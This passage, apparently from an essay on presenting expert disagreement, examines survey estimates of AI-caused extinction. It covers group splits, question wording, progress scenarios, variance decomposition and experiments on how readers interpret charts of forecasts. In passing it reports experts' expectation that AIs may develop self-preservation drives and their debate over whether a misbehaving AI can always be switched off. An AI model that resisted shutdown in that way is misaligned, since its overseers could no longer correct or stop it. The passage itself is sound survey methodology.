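Estimates varied much more within each group than between groups. The superforecasters' nonzero answers, including a few extreme ones, spanned about eleven orders of magnitude. Two AI experts gave answers far below the rest of their group, and the other 27 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, or almost three orders of magnitude. A person's group therefore helps little in predicting their estimate. The 15 experts on existential risk in general agreed most closely, with answers spanning one or two orders of magnitude.

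The size of the gap also depends on the deadline:

| AI-caused extinction by | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.02 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 1.1 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 2.6 |

On a linear axis the groups move apart as the deadline gets later, and on a log-probability axis they move together.

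The tournament's 14 nuclear experts had a median of 3% for extinction through nuclear war by 2100, 40 times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Specialists' higher estimates are therefore not unique to AI, and they may not mean that knowledge of AI makes people more worried about it. Specialists in both fields may know something that superforecasters miss. People who fear a danger may also be more likely to specialise in it, or superforecasters may be too quick to dismiss events without precedent. Data from the panels can't separate these explanations, because people weren't assigned to professions at random.

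The organisers later also split participants by their accuracy on short-term questions. Among the experts, accuracy had no meaningful relationship with long-term risk estimates, so one side being better at near-term forecasting doesn't explain the disagreement. Among the general public, more accurate forecasters tended to give lower risk estimates.

### Small groups and groups chosen late

The median of a polarized panel is even less stable in small groups. If an analyst randomly draws two separate groups of five from the twenty invented experts, there is about a 40% chance that one group's median will be 0.1% or lower and the other's 10% or higher. The medians would then differ by a factor of at least 100 by chance alone. Grace and colleagues report that even the fairly united group of 15 in the tournament had a median of 4.75%, with a 95% interval from 1.9% to 14%.

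Analysts who try enough splits can also find a difference by chance. If they split the experts by twenty characteristics unrelated to the estimates, such as age, country or employer, the chance of at least one difference being significant at the usual 5% level is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The best protection is to choose the splits before seeing the answers. Otherwise, the analyst can check whether the difference reappears in the next wave.

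Groups are most misleading when they are defined by the answers themselves. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people because they disagreed. The "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. Recruiting people this way was sensible for studying why they disagreed, but it means that a histogram of all 22 estimates would show two camps regardless of how common each view is.

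*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Severin Field, 2025) reports on a survey of 111 AI experts, who rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale. Field found two clusters of belief, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Those who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation were more likely to want researchers to worry about catastrophe.

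These are clusters of statements, not of people. The same correlations would appear if the experts were spread evenly along a line from one view to the other, with most of them in the middle. One could test for two camps by adding up each person's ratings into a single score and plotting a dot for each person. Field instead shows a network that includes only the statements with the strongest correlations and links two statements only if their correlation is at least 0.25. This selection may make the clusters look more separate than they are. The ratings also aren't probabilities, so readers can't match them to peaks in a chart of extinction estimates.

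Familiarity with the subject explains only part of the division. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of those who didn't. But the correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so knowing that term accounts for about 5% of the variation in the ratings.

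Comparisons by profession are even weaker. On the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. All nine published averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had only seven people. Most of them had taken part in the same fellowship. The direction of the difference is unsurprising, but its size could easily change in another sample of seven.

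### Three questions about extinction

Wording is easier to test, because a survey team can assign it at random. Any difference between the groups must then come from the question or from chance. The 2023 Expert Survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three versions. One group answered the general question, estimating the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another answered the control question, estimating the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The third group answered the general question with a deadline of 100 years.

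| Question | Respondents | Median | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Extinction through loss of control is one way for AI to cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than AI causing extinction by any means. Yet answers to the loss-of-control question were slightly higher than answers to the general question. The difference of four percentage points could be due to chance in groups of this size. If it is real, describing a mechanism may have made the danger easier to imagine. Adding a deadline lowered the answers, as expected, and the ten-point gap between the loss-of-control and deadline questions is too large to be due to chance.

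More importantly, the split changes little with the wording. Under every wording, at least four in ten researchers answered 10% or more, and roughly half or more answered less than 10%. The disagreement therefore can't be due to different people receiving different questions.

The format of a question can matter more than its wording. When researchers divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean of 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general extinction question. The effect was even larger for dates. Researchers asked for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing put it 17 years away. For those asked to give probabilities for fixed years, the equivalent figure was 34 years. If a chart combined both halves of the sample, some of the spread would come from the question format.

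A split by wording also tests only the differences that the survey team thought of. Two people who read the same question can still disagree about what counts as "disempowerment". Asking about extinction and disempowerment separately, then plotting the answers in two panels, would show how much of the disagreement depends on that word.

### Slow and rapid progress

Experts may also give different answers because they imagine different futures. In its ninth wave, from May to June 2026, LEAP asked its panel to assume a pace of progress before estimating the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. In the slow scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians for the experts:

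| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

Without assuming a scenario, LEAP's experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). Each expert's overall estimate should be the average of their estimates for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. In February 2026, the panel's median chance of rapid progress was 20%. Twenty percent of 5% is one percentage point, so about half of the 2% risk by 2050 would come from a scenario the experts considered fairly unlikely. This calculation is rough because medians don't have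 to add up the way one person's probabilities do.

Overall estimates can form separate clusters just because experts assign different probabilities to the scenarios. Suppose that two experts both put the risk at 20% if AI progress is rapid and 1% if it isn't. One gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other gives it 60%. Their overall estimates are 2.9% and 12.4%, so on a single chart they seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is. If each scenario has its own panel, their dots coincide in both. A third panel showing each expert's probability of rapid progress makes their actual disagreement visible.

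The medians don't show how much LEAP's experts disagree within each scenario, but the experts' written explanations suggest considerable disagreement. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity, and others were less confident. A chart with a dot for each expert in each scenario would show this disagreement, ideally with a line joining each expert's two dots. For one calculation, the institute divided each expert's estimate for AI by the same expert's estimate for a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

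Scenarios also leave room for interpretation. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the slow scenario in LEAP's first report was "extremely aggressive". One reply was that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covers anything slower. That reading seems fair, but it means two people who answer for "slow progress" may be imagining quite different worlds.

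The difference between the panels also can't be attributed entirely to speed, because an expert may think that rapid progress is most likely in a world with weak regulation, and include the risk from weak regulation in the answer. The institute claims only that the scenarios partly identify the extra risk.

### Dividing the variation

Panels show whether a split matters, and a formula can measure how much. Murphy and colleagues use the *law of total variance*, the same rule that divided the variance of the twenty estimates into uncertainty and disagreement. On a question about a quantity, each expert i has a personal distribution with a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ. Pooling all the distributions with equal weight gives

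total variance = average of σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

Suppose two experts forecast the share of work hours that AI will assist. Their forecasts have means of 10% and 26%, and both have a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of σᵢ² is 64. The means are each 8 points from their midpoint of 18%, so their variance is also 64. The total variance is 128, half from personal uncertainty and half from disagreement.

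The variation in LEAP's real answers divides almost as evenly. Across all the questions in its first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to uncertainty within experts and 51% to disagreement between them. The balance varies by question. For the share of work hours assisted by generative AI, disagreement accounts for 35% of the variation in forecasts for 2025 and 47% in those for 2030. The standard deviation of the pooled distribution also grows, from 5.7 points to 22, so both components increase, but disagreement increases faster.

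Most experts gave only three quantiles, so these figures depend on the assumed shape of the curve the team fitted to them. The tails of that curve, which no expert stated, can greatly affect the variance. The even division applies only to forecasts of quantities, not to estimates of catastrophe.

The same formula works for groups, with each group's mean and variance in place of each expert's. When the twenty estimates are measured in percentage points, profession accounts for 35% of their variance and wording for 2%. On a logarithmic scale, which excludes the estimate of zero, profession accounts for 70%. Its share is lower on the percentage scale because most of the variance there comes from differences among the specialists, whose answers run from 1% to 90%. In the Expert Survey, the three wordings account for only about 0.5% of the variation in whether a researcher answered 10% or more.

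In another survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists and AI experts forecast economic growth, employment, household income and wealth inequality. The survey divided their forecasts by scenario as well as by person. For growth in 2030, the difference between rapid progress and the slower scenarios explained 5% of the variation. Disagreement within the scenarios explained 16%, and personal uncertainty within them explained 79%. The scenarios explained at most about 5% for any outcome, partly because most respondents thought rapid progress unlikely.

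Assuming rapid progress did not bring the forecasts together either. The pooled standard deviation for growth in 2030 was 1.95 points in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.50 overall. The pace of AI progress probably affects the risk of catastrophe more than it affects household income, so the scenarios may explain more of the variation in risk estimates. But experts who agree on a scenario may still disagree about the risk.

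### Charts with only group averages

Many published comparisons show only one mark per group. Some charts in LEAP's report, for example, plot just the median expert and the median member of the public. For the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the medians are 18% and 10%. A reader could easily think that nearly all experts expect more AI use than nearly all of the public.

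Murphy and colleagues also report *Cliff's δ*, which uses every answer. It pairs each expert with each member of the public, and subtracts the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is lower from the share in which it is higher. A value of 1 means that every expert is above every member of the public, and 0 means that neither group tends to be higher. For work hours it is 0.29, so a randomly chosen expert gives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. In roughly one pair in three, the member of the public expects more AI use.

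For the twenty estimates, Cliff's δ is 0.94 between the specialists and the forecasters and 0.13 between the two wordings. Cliff's δ depends only on the order of the answers, so it is the same on any probability axis, unlike the shares of variance. A designer could print δ between two panels.

Experiments suggest that readers exaggerate differences between groups when a chart shows only averages. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2019), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, compared more than 86,000 people by gender, age, education, income, country and religion on 22 variables such as values and trust. Two groups' answers were on average over 90% similar. Bar charts with a shortened vertical axis led laypeople to badly underestimate this similarity. Information about how much the groups had in common gave them a more accurate impression and a more favourable attitude towards the other group.

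The overlap can be large even when the averages clearly differ. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large, but if two groups have normally distributed answers with the same standard deviation and means that far apart, the two curves still share 69% of their area.

Charts of averages may also affect how readers explain a difference. In four experiments described in *Dispersion vs Disparity*, Holder and Xiong (2022) showed online participants charts of differences in social outcomes between groups of people. Some charts hid the variation within each group, as bar charts do, and others emphasised it with jittered dots or wide intervals. Participants who saw the variation agreed less that the groups' own qualities caused the differences.

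Neither team studied expert forecasts, and a person's view of AI risk is a belief, so it is more reasonable to explain it by that person's knowledge and reasoning. Still, a chart with one bar for safety researchers and another for industry makes it easy to dismiss one group as alarmists or the other as complacent. Plotting each person's estimate as a dot behind the group averages would show how many people in each group don't fit that description.

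## What readers conclude from a picture of disagreement

A reader can read every value on a chart correctly and still draw a poor conclusion. When they see that experts disagree, some readers may trust all of them less, some may side with the camp they already liked, and others may settle on a middle figure that no expert gave. The experiments on these reactions mostly concern epidemics, product reviews and party politics, so applying their results to AI risk takes some care.

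### Filling in a bare range

News stories often reduce a survey to a range, such as "most experts put the risk between 0.01% and 20%", so readers have to imagine how the answers are spread within it. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of what people imagine, which found large differences from person to person. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people who saw only a range pictured either a flat distribution or a hump in the middle, and some pictured a U shape, with values piled up at both ends.

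Of the three shapes, the U would be the best guess for the twenty estimates on a logarithmic axis. A reader who imagines a hump between 0.01% and 20% will probably place most of the experts near 10%, and will miss the group with low estimates. The ranges in these studies described the precision of a forecast, not the opinions of a panel, but Dieckmann and colleagues found that people perceived the ranges similarly whether the uncertain quantity was a probability or an outcome.

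They also found that people were more likely to picture a hump when the range came with a best estimate. That helps when the real distribution has a hump, but it probably does harm when the panel is polarized, because "a median of 3%, with the middle half from 0.01% to 20%" leads readers to imagine many experts around 3%, where there are almost none. The sentence needs a few more words, such as "and only two of the twenty between 0.1% and 10%".

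Being good with numbers doesn't solve the problem. In the studies by Dieckmann and colleagues, more numerate people were more likely to see a roughly normal distribution. In *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, more numerate people made more accurate estimates overall but were more prone to assume a nearly flat distribution. The two results conflict, and neither shape has two camps. A bar graph of an average doesn't convey the shape either. When Wilmer and Kerns asked people to draw the data behind such graphs, one in three drew values spread about evenly over the whole range.

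Ranges can also alarm people. In an early study described in the same review, Johnson and Slovic showed a convenience sample of Americans a message that gave the chance of cancer from a chemical in drinking water as 1 in a million, but possibly as low as zero or as high as 10 in a million. About half of the respondents thought the highest number was the correct one. A news story about a survey could have a similar effect if it mentions a top answer of 90%.

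*Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which readers' motivations also affected the distribution they perceived behind an ambiguous range. A graph of the distribution weakened this effect, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority. This is a strong argument against showing only a range on a contested subject, because a sceptic and a worrier can read the same "0.01% to 20%" and each imagine most of the experts at their own end.

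### Two bins and the tallest bar

Readers who see the whole distribution don't have to guess its shape, but they may still simplify it. Fisher and Keil (2018, *The Binary Bias*) found in six studies with 1,851 participants that people tend to sort evidence into two groups and give too little weight to how extreme each item is.

In one study described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, 605 people each read 17 claims about a single topic, for example that a medication makes hunger twice as likely or four times less likely, and then rated their overall impression. Fisher and Keil calculated an "imbalance score" for each set, the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, counting strong and weak claims equally. The score predicted people's impressions, as did the first claim they read. Two further studies found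 the same pattern with bar charts, pie charts, verbal descriptions and dot plots.

The imbalance score of the twenty estimates depends on the threshold a reader chooses. At a threshold of 10%, nine experts are at or above it and eleven are below, so the score is −2 and the panel leans towards "safe". At 1%, the score is +2 and the same panel leans towards "dangerous". If all nine members of the high camp lowered their estimates to exactly 10%, the mean would drop from 14.8% to 4.8%, but neither score would change.

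Ignoring how extreme an estimate is does almost no harm when a reader groups 0.0001% with 0.001%, but it does much more when the reader groups 10% with 90%. This is another reason for survey teams to report more than one threshold.

Online shoppers read ratings in much the same way. *Seeing Stars* (Fisher, Newman and Dhar, 2018) found that people separate good ratings (four and five stars) from bad ones (one and two) but don't distinguish enough within each group. *Weighting ratings* (Ocean, 2023) found a lower boundary between good and bad. In two experiments, each participant judged ten products or services from charts of their ratings. Participants treated ratings of three stars and up as roughly equally good, while one-star ratings sharply lowered their judgments.

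The average rating was nevertheless the strongest influence on these judgments. When Ocean removed the one-star and five-star ratings without changing the average, people's opinions of the products did not change significantly overall. If readers of expert surveys behave like shoppers, a mean printed beside a chart may shape their impression more than the spread does. Kale and colleagues found only a slight bias from added averages, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

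Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Histogram Distortion Bias in Consumer Choices*, propose a different shortcut, in which the tallest bars get too much weight wherever they stand. In their experiments, people sometimes preferred a product with a lower average rating because of the shape of its histogram. Their model replaces a bar's true share, p, with

t(p) = p + λp²

and then rescales the results to add up to 100%. A positive λ exaggerates tall bars. Lu and colleagues illustrate the formula with λ = 5, and the same value shows what the bias could do to the twenty estimates. On a percentage axis with ten-point bins, the bar below 10% holds 55% of the experts and would seem to hold 75%. With one bar per decade and a separate column for the zero, the tallest bar is the one from 10% upward. It holds 45% of the experts and would seem to hold 62%. A reader could therefore conclude from one histogram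 that three-quarters of the panel see little risk, and from the other that a clear majority see a risk of at least one in ten.

Printing the number of people on each bar lets readers check their impression against the counts, even if nobody has estimated λ for expert surveys.

### Several forecasts on one chart

Epidemic forecasts are closer to AI risk than product ratings are, because they reflect experts' disagreement about the future rather than differences in taste. *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) reports three experiments that tested charts of American COVID-19 deaths on 1,299 US residents. In the first, 200 people each saw 16 charts, each showing either a single median line, two to 15 forecasts from different research groups, or a 95% confidence interval. They rated each chart's trustworthiness from 0 to 100 and said whether deaths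 would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

| Chart | Trust compared with the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Single median line | 10.5 points lower |
| Two forecasts | 35.9 points lower |
| Five forecasts | 26.4 points lower |
| Nine forecasts | 19.5 points lower |
| Fifteen forecasts | 18.6 points lower |

People trusted the tidiest charts most. Among charts with several forecasts, trust generally rose with the number of lines up to about nine and then levelled off. Giving each line its own colour reduced trust by about five points.

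But the charts that people trusted most also led to some of the worst predictions. Weekly deaths fell by 32% over the two weeks, from 8,457 to 5,716, and people were less likely to expect a fall with the interval or the median line than with most of the charts that showed several forecasts. A second experiment with 299 people gave a similar result. Both experiments used forecasts for the same week, however, so the ranking might have been different if deaths had risen.

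Two conflicting forecasts seem to be especially hard to use. In the second experiment, 49 of the 99 people who saw two forecasts were unsure which way deaths would go, compared with six of those who saw the single line and five of those who saw the interval. This matters for polarized panels because a chart with two tight clusters may look more like two rival forecasts than fifteen overlapping ones. Adding one optimistic or pessimistic outlier to the interval also left 20 to 24 people in 100 unsure.

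Participants' explanations suggest why reactions differ so much. About 14% said they trusted a chart more when it had more forecasts, and 6% said they trusted it less. Roughly 17% relied on their existing beliefs about the pandemic and often distrusted forecasts that contradicted those beliefs. Many did not understand why the forecasters disagreed. Thirty-five people thought each line used data from different states, although the label said the forecasts covered the whole country. A sentence explaining why the experts disagree might therefore help as much as a better chart.

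In the third experiment, Padilla and colleagues showed 800 people the same shaded band, with captions that called it a 25%, 50%, 95% or 99% interval. Average trust was 51 for the 25% label, 53 for 50%, 70 for 95% and 67 for 99%. A survey team that wants its chart to look reliable therefore has a reason to show a 95% confidence interval for the median instead of a band covering the middle half of the experts' estimates, even though only the band shows how much the experts disagree.

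Later work has looked for a way to show fewer forecasts without hiding the disagreement. *Designing and Evaluating Sampling Strategies for Multiple-Forecast Visualization (MFV)* (2024) compared several methods on 14 measures, including trust and surprise at the real outcome. No method was best on all of them. Grouping similar forecasts into clusters and showing one forecast chosen at random from each led to the most accurate predictions on average. For the twenty estimates, two clusters would mean two dots, perhaps at 0.01% and 20%. This would show the split clearly but hide how many estimates are in each cluster, and it would produce the same kind of two-forecast chart that people found confusing.

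People also rely on details that carry no information. In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues observed some participants using the points where lines crossed or ended. On a probability axis, a stack of dots at a round number or a lone dot at the edge could attract attention in the same way.

### When viewers see their own side

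Viewers of an opinion chart also learn what people like them think. Holder and Bearfield (2023), in *Polarizing Political Polls*, tested whether this changes the viewers' own opinions. After an exploratory experiment on gun policy with 927 people, they ran another with 1,212 Americans, using invented poll results on five less familiar issues, such as importing prescription drugs from Canada. Some participants saw a chart with separate marks for Democrats and Republicans, some read a sentence stating which party was in favour, and some saw a chart with one mark for all US adults. A control group saw a neutral picture. Everyone then rated their own support from 0 to 100.

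The poll numbers were random within plausible limits, yet people moved towards what their own party appeared to think. In the control group, left-leaning and right-leaning participants were about 12 points apart on average. The gap was 15 points among those who read the sentence and 20 among those who saw the party chart. People who saw the mark for all adults also moved towards it, but the gap between the parties did not change significantly.

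Holder and Bearfield hoped that showing the variety of opinion within each party would help. In a third experiment, with 750 people, they added several hundred jittered dots for individual voters. The gap between the parties was 13 points wider than in the control group. Dots for US adults in general, without party labels, made no significant difference. It isn't clear why the party dots backfired. Holder and Bearfield suggest that seeing extreme individuals may have made extreme views seem normal, or that the extra red and blue may have strengthened people's sense of party identity.

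This complicates the advice to put individual dots behind group averages. Holder found in earlier work with Xiong that dots can discourage stereotypes about other groups, but they may also push viewers further towards their own group. Most readers are neither superforecasters nor AI researchers, so they have no obvious side in a chart that compares the two. A chart that splits the public's estimates by political party does give them a side, so there should be a good reason for publishing one from an AI survey.

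Conformity also means something different when the opinions are expert probabilities. Support for an estate tax is largely a matter of values, and a random poll result gives nobody a reason to change theirs. But a specialist's estimate is evidence, though perhaps weak, about what will happen, so a layperson who moves from 1% towards a panel's answers may be learning from the panel.

### One number or the whole spread

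Survey teams have to decide how much of this disagreement to show the public. If they show all of it, people may use it as an excuse to ignore the experts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the probability is effectively zero. Someone who sees two prominent researchers that far apart may well conclude that neither knows anything. The paper warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, much as scepticism about climate science delayed policy.

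The best evidence for this worry is that two conflicting forecasts produced low trust and widespread uncertainty. Padilla and colleagues also cite a study by Leffrang and Müller, in which people who saw many possible COVID-19 paths were less willing to adjust their own predictions than people who saw one line or an interval.

A single number is also much easier to act on. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning, before takeoff, of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. According to Axios, people outside the AI labs increasingly hear the warnings about AI as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment. But the comparison depends on leaving out the disagreement among experts. If nine of Boeing's twenty safety engineers put the chance at 0.1% or below and nine put it at 10% or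 above, a passenger would want to know about the split, and probably the reasons for it.

Those who favour the full spread can argue that trust is a poor measure of success, because the COVID-19 participants most trusted the charts that helped them least. When experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, it is reasonable to trust their average less. Seeing many forecasts may also make people take a danger more seriously. In an earlier study by Padilla's team, charts with six selected forecasts or all 35 available led people to see COVID-19 as a greater risk to themselves and others than they had before.

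Readers may pick the camp they like with either format. People can still reject a single number, and bare ranges seem to encourage wishful reading more than graphs do. The strongest evidence for side-taking comes from charts with party labels, which a survey team can leave out. On balance, the experiments support showing the spread without group labels, with a sentence giving the number of experts in each camp. They give much less support to showing two clusters with no explanation.

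Layering the information is a sensible compromise. On a website, readers could start with the sentence and open the chart if they wanted more. The European Food Safety Authority divides its audience into three levels of expertise and gives each a different amount of detail, although Hart and colleagues say some of their guidance rests on judgment because evidence was missing. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, would go further and give policymakers other tools for handling uncertainty, since there is little empirical evidence for estimating the probability of AI catastrophe.

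None of these experiments showed people a distribution of AI risk estimates. The survey at the Harvard event, reported in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, is closer in subject, but it measured the effect of a talk, a discussion and a question session. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was 70%. Among those with little prior familiarity, 60% had moved to a higher range and none to a lower one. Newcomers' estimates can evidently change a lot in one evening, so the way a chart presents expert estimates could matter most for them. The survey can't show whether the arguments or the mood of the room changed their estimates.

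An experiment with the twenty estimates could test the rival predictions. One group would see only the median, another the unlabelled dots and a third no estimates. All participants would then give their own probability and rate their trust in the experts. If the dots make people dismiss the panel, those who see them should report low trust and give answers similar to those of the group that saw no estimates. If the dots make people side with one camp of experts, technology enthusiasts should answer near 0.01% and worriers near 20%. The researchers should measure attitudes to technology beforehand but not ask for a probability until the end, because Holder and Bearfield's pilot studies suggested that people who have already stated an opinion try to stay consistent with it.
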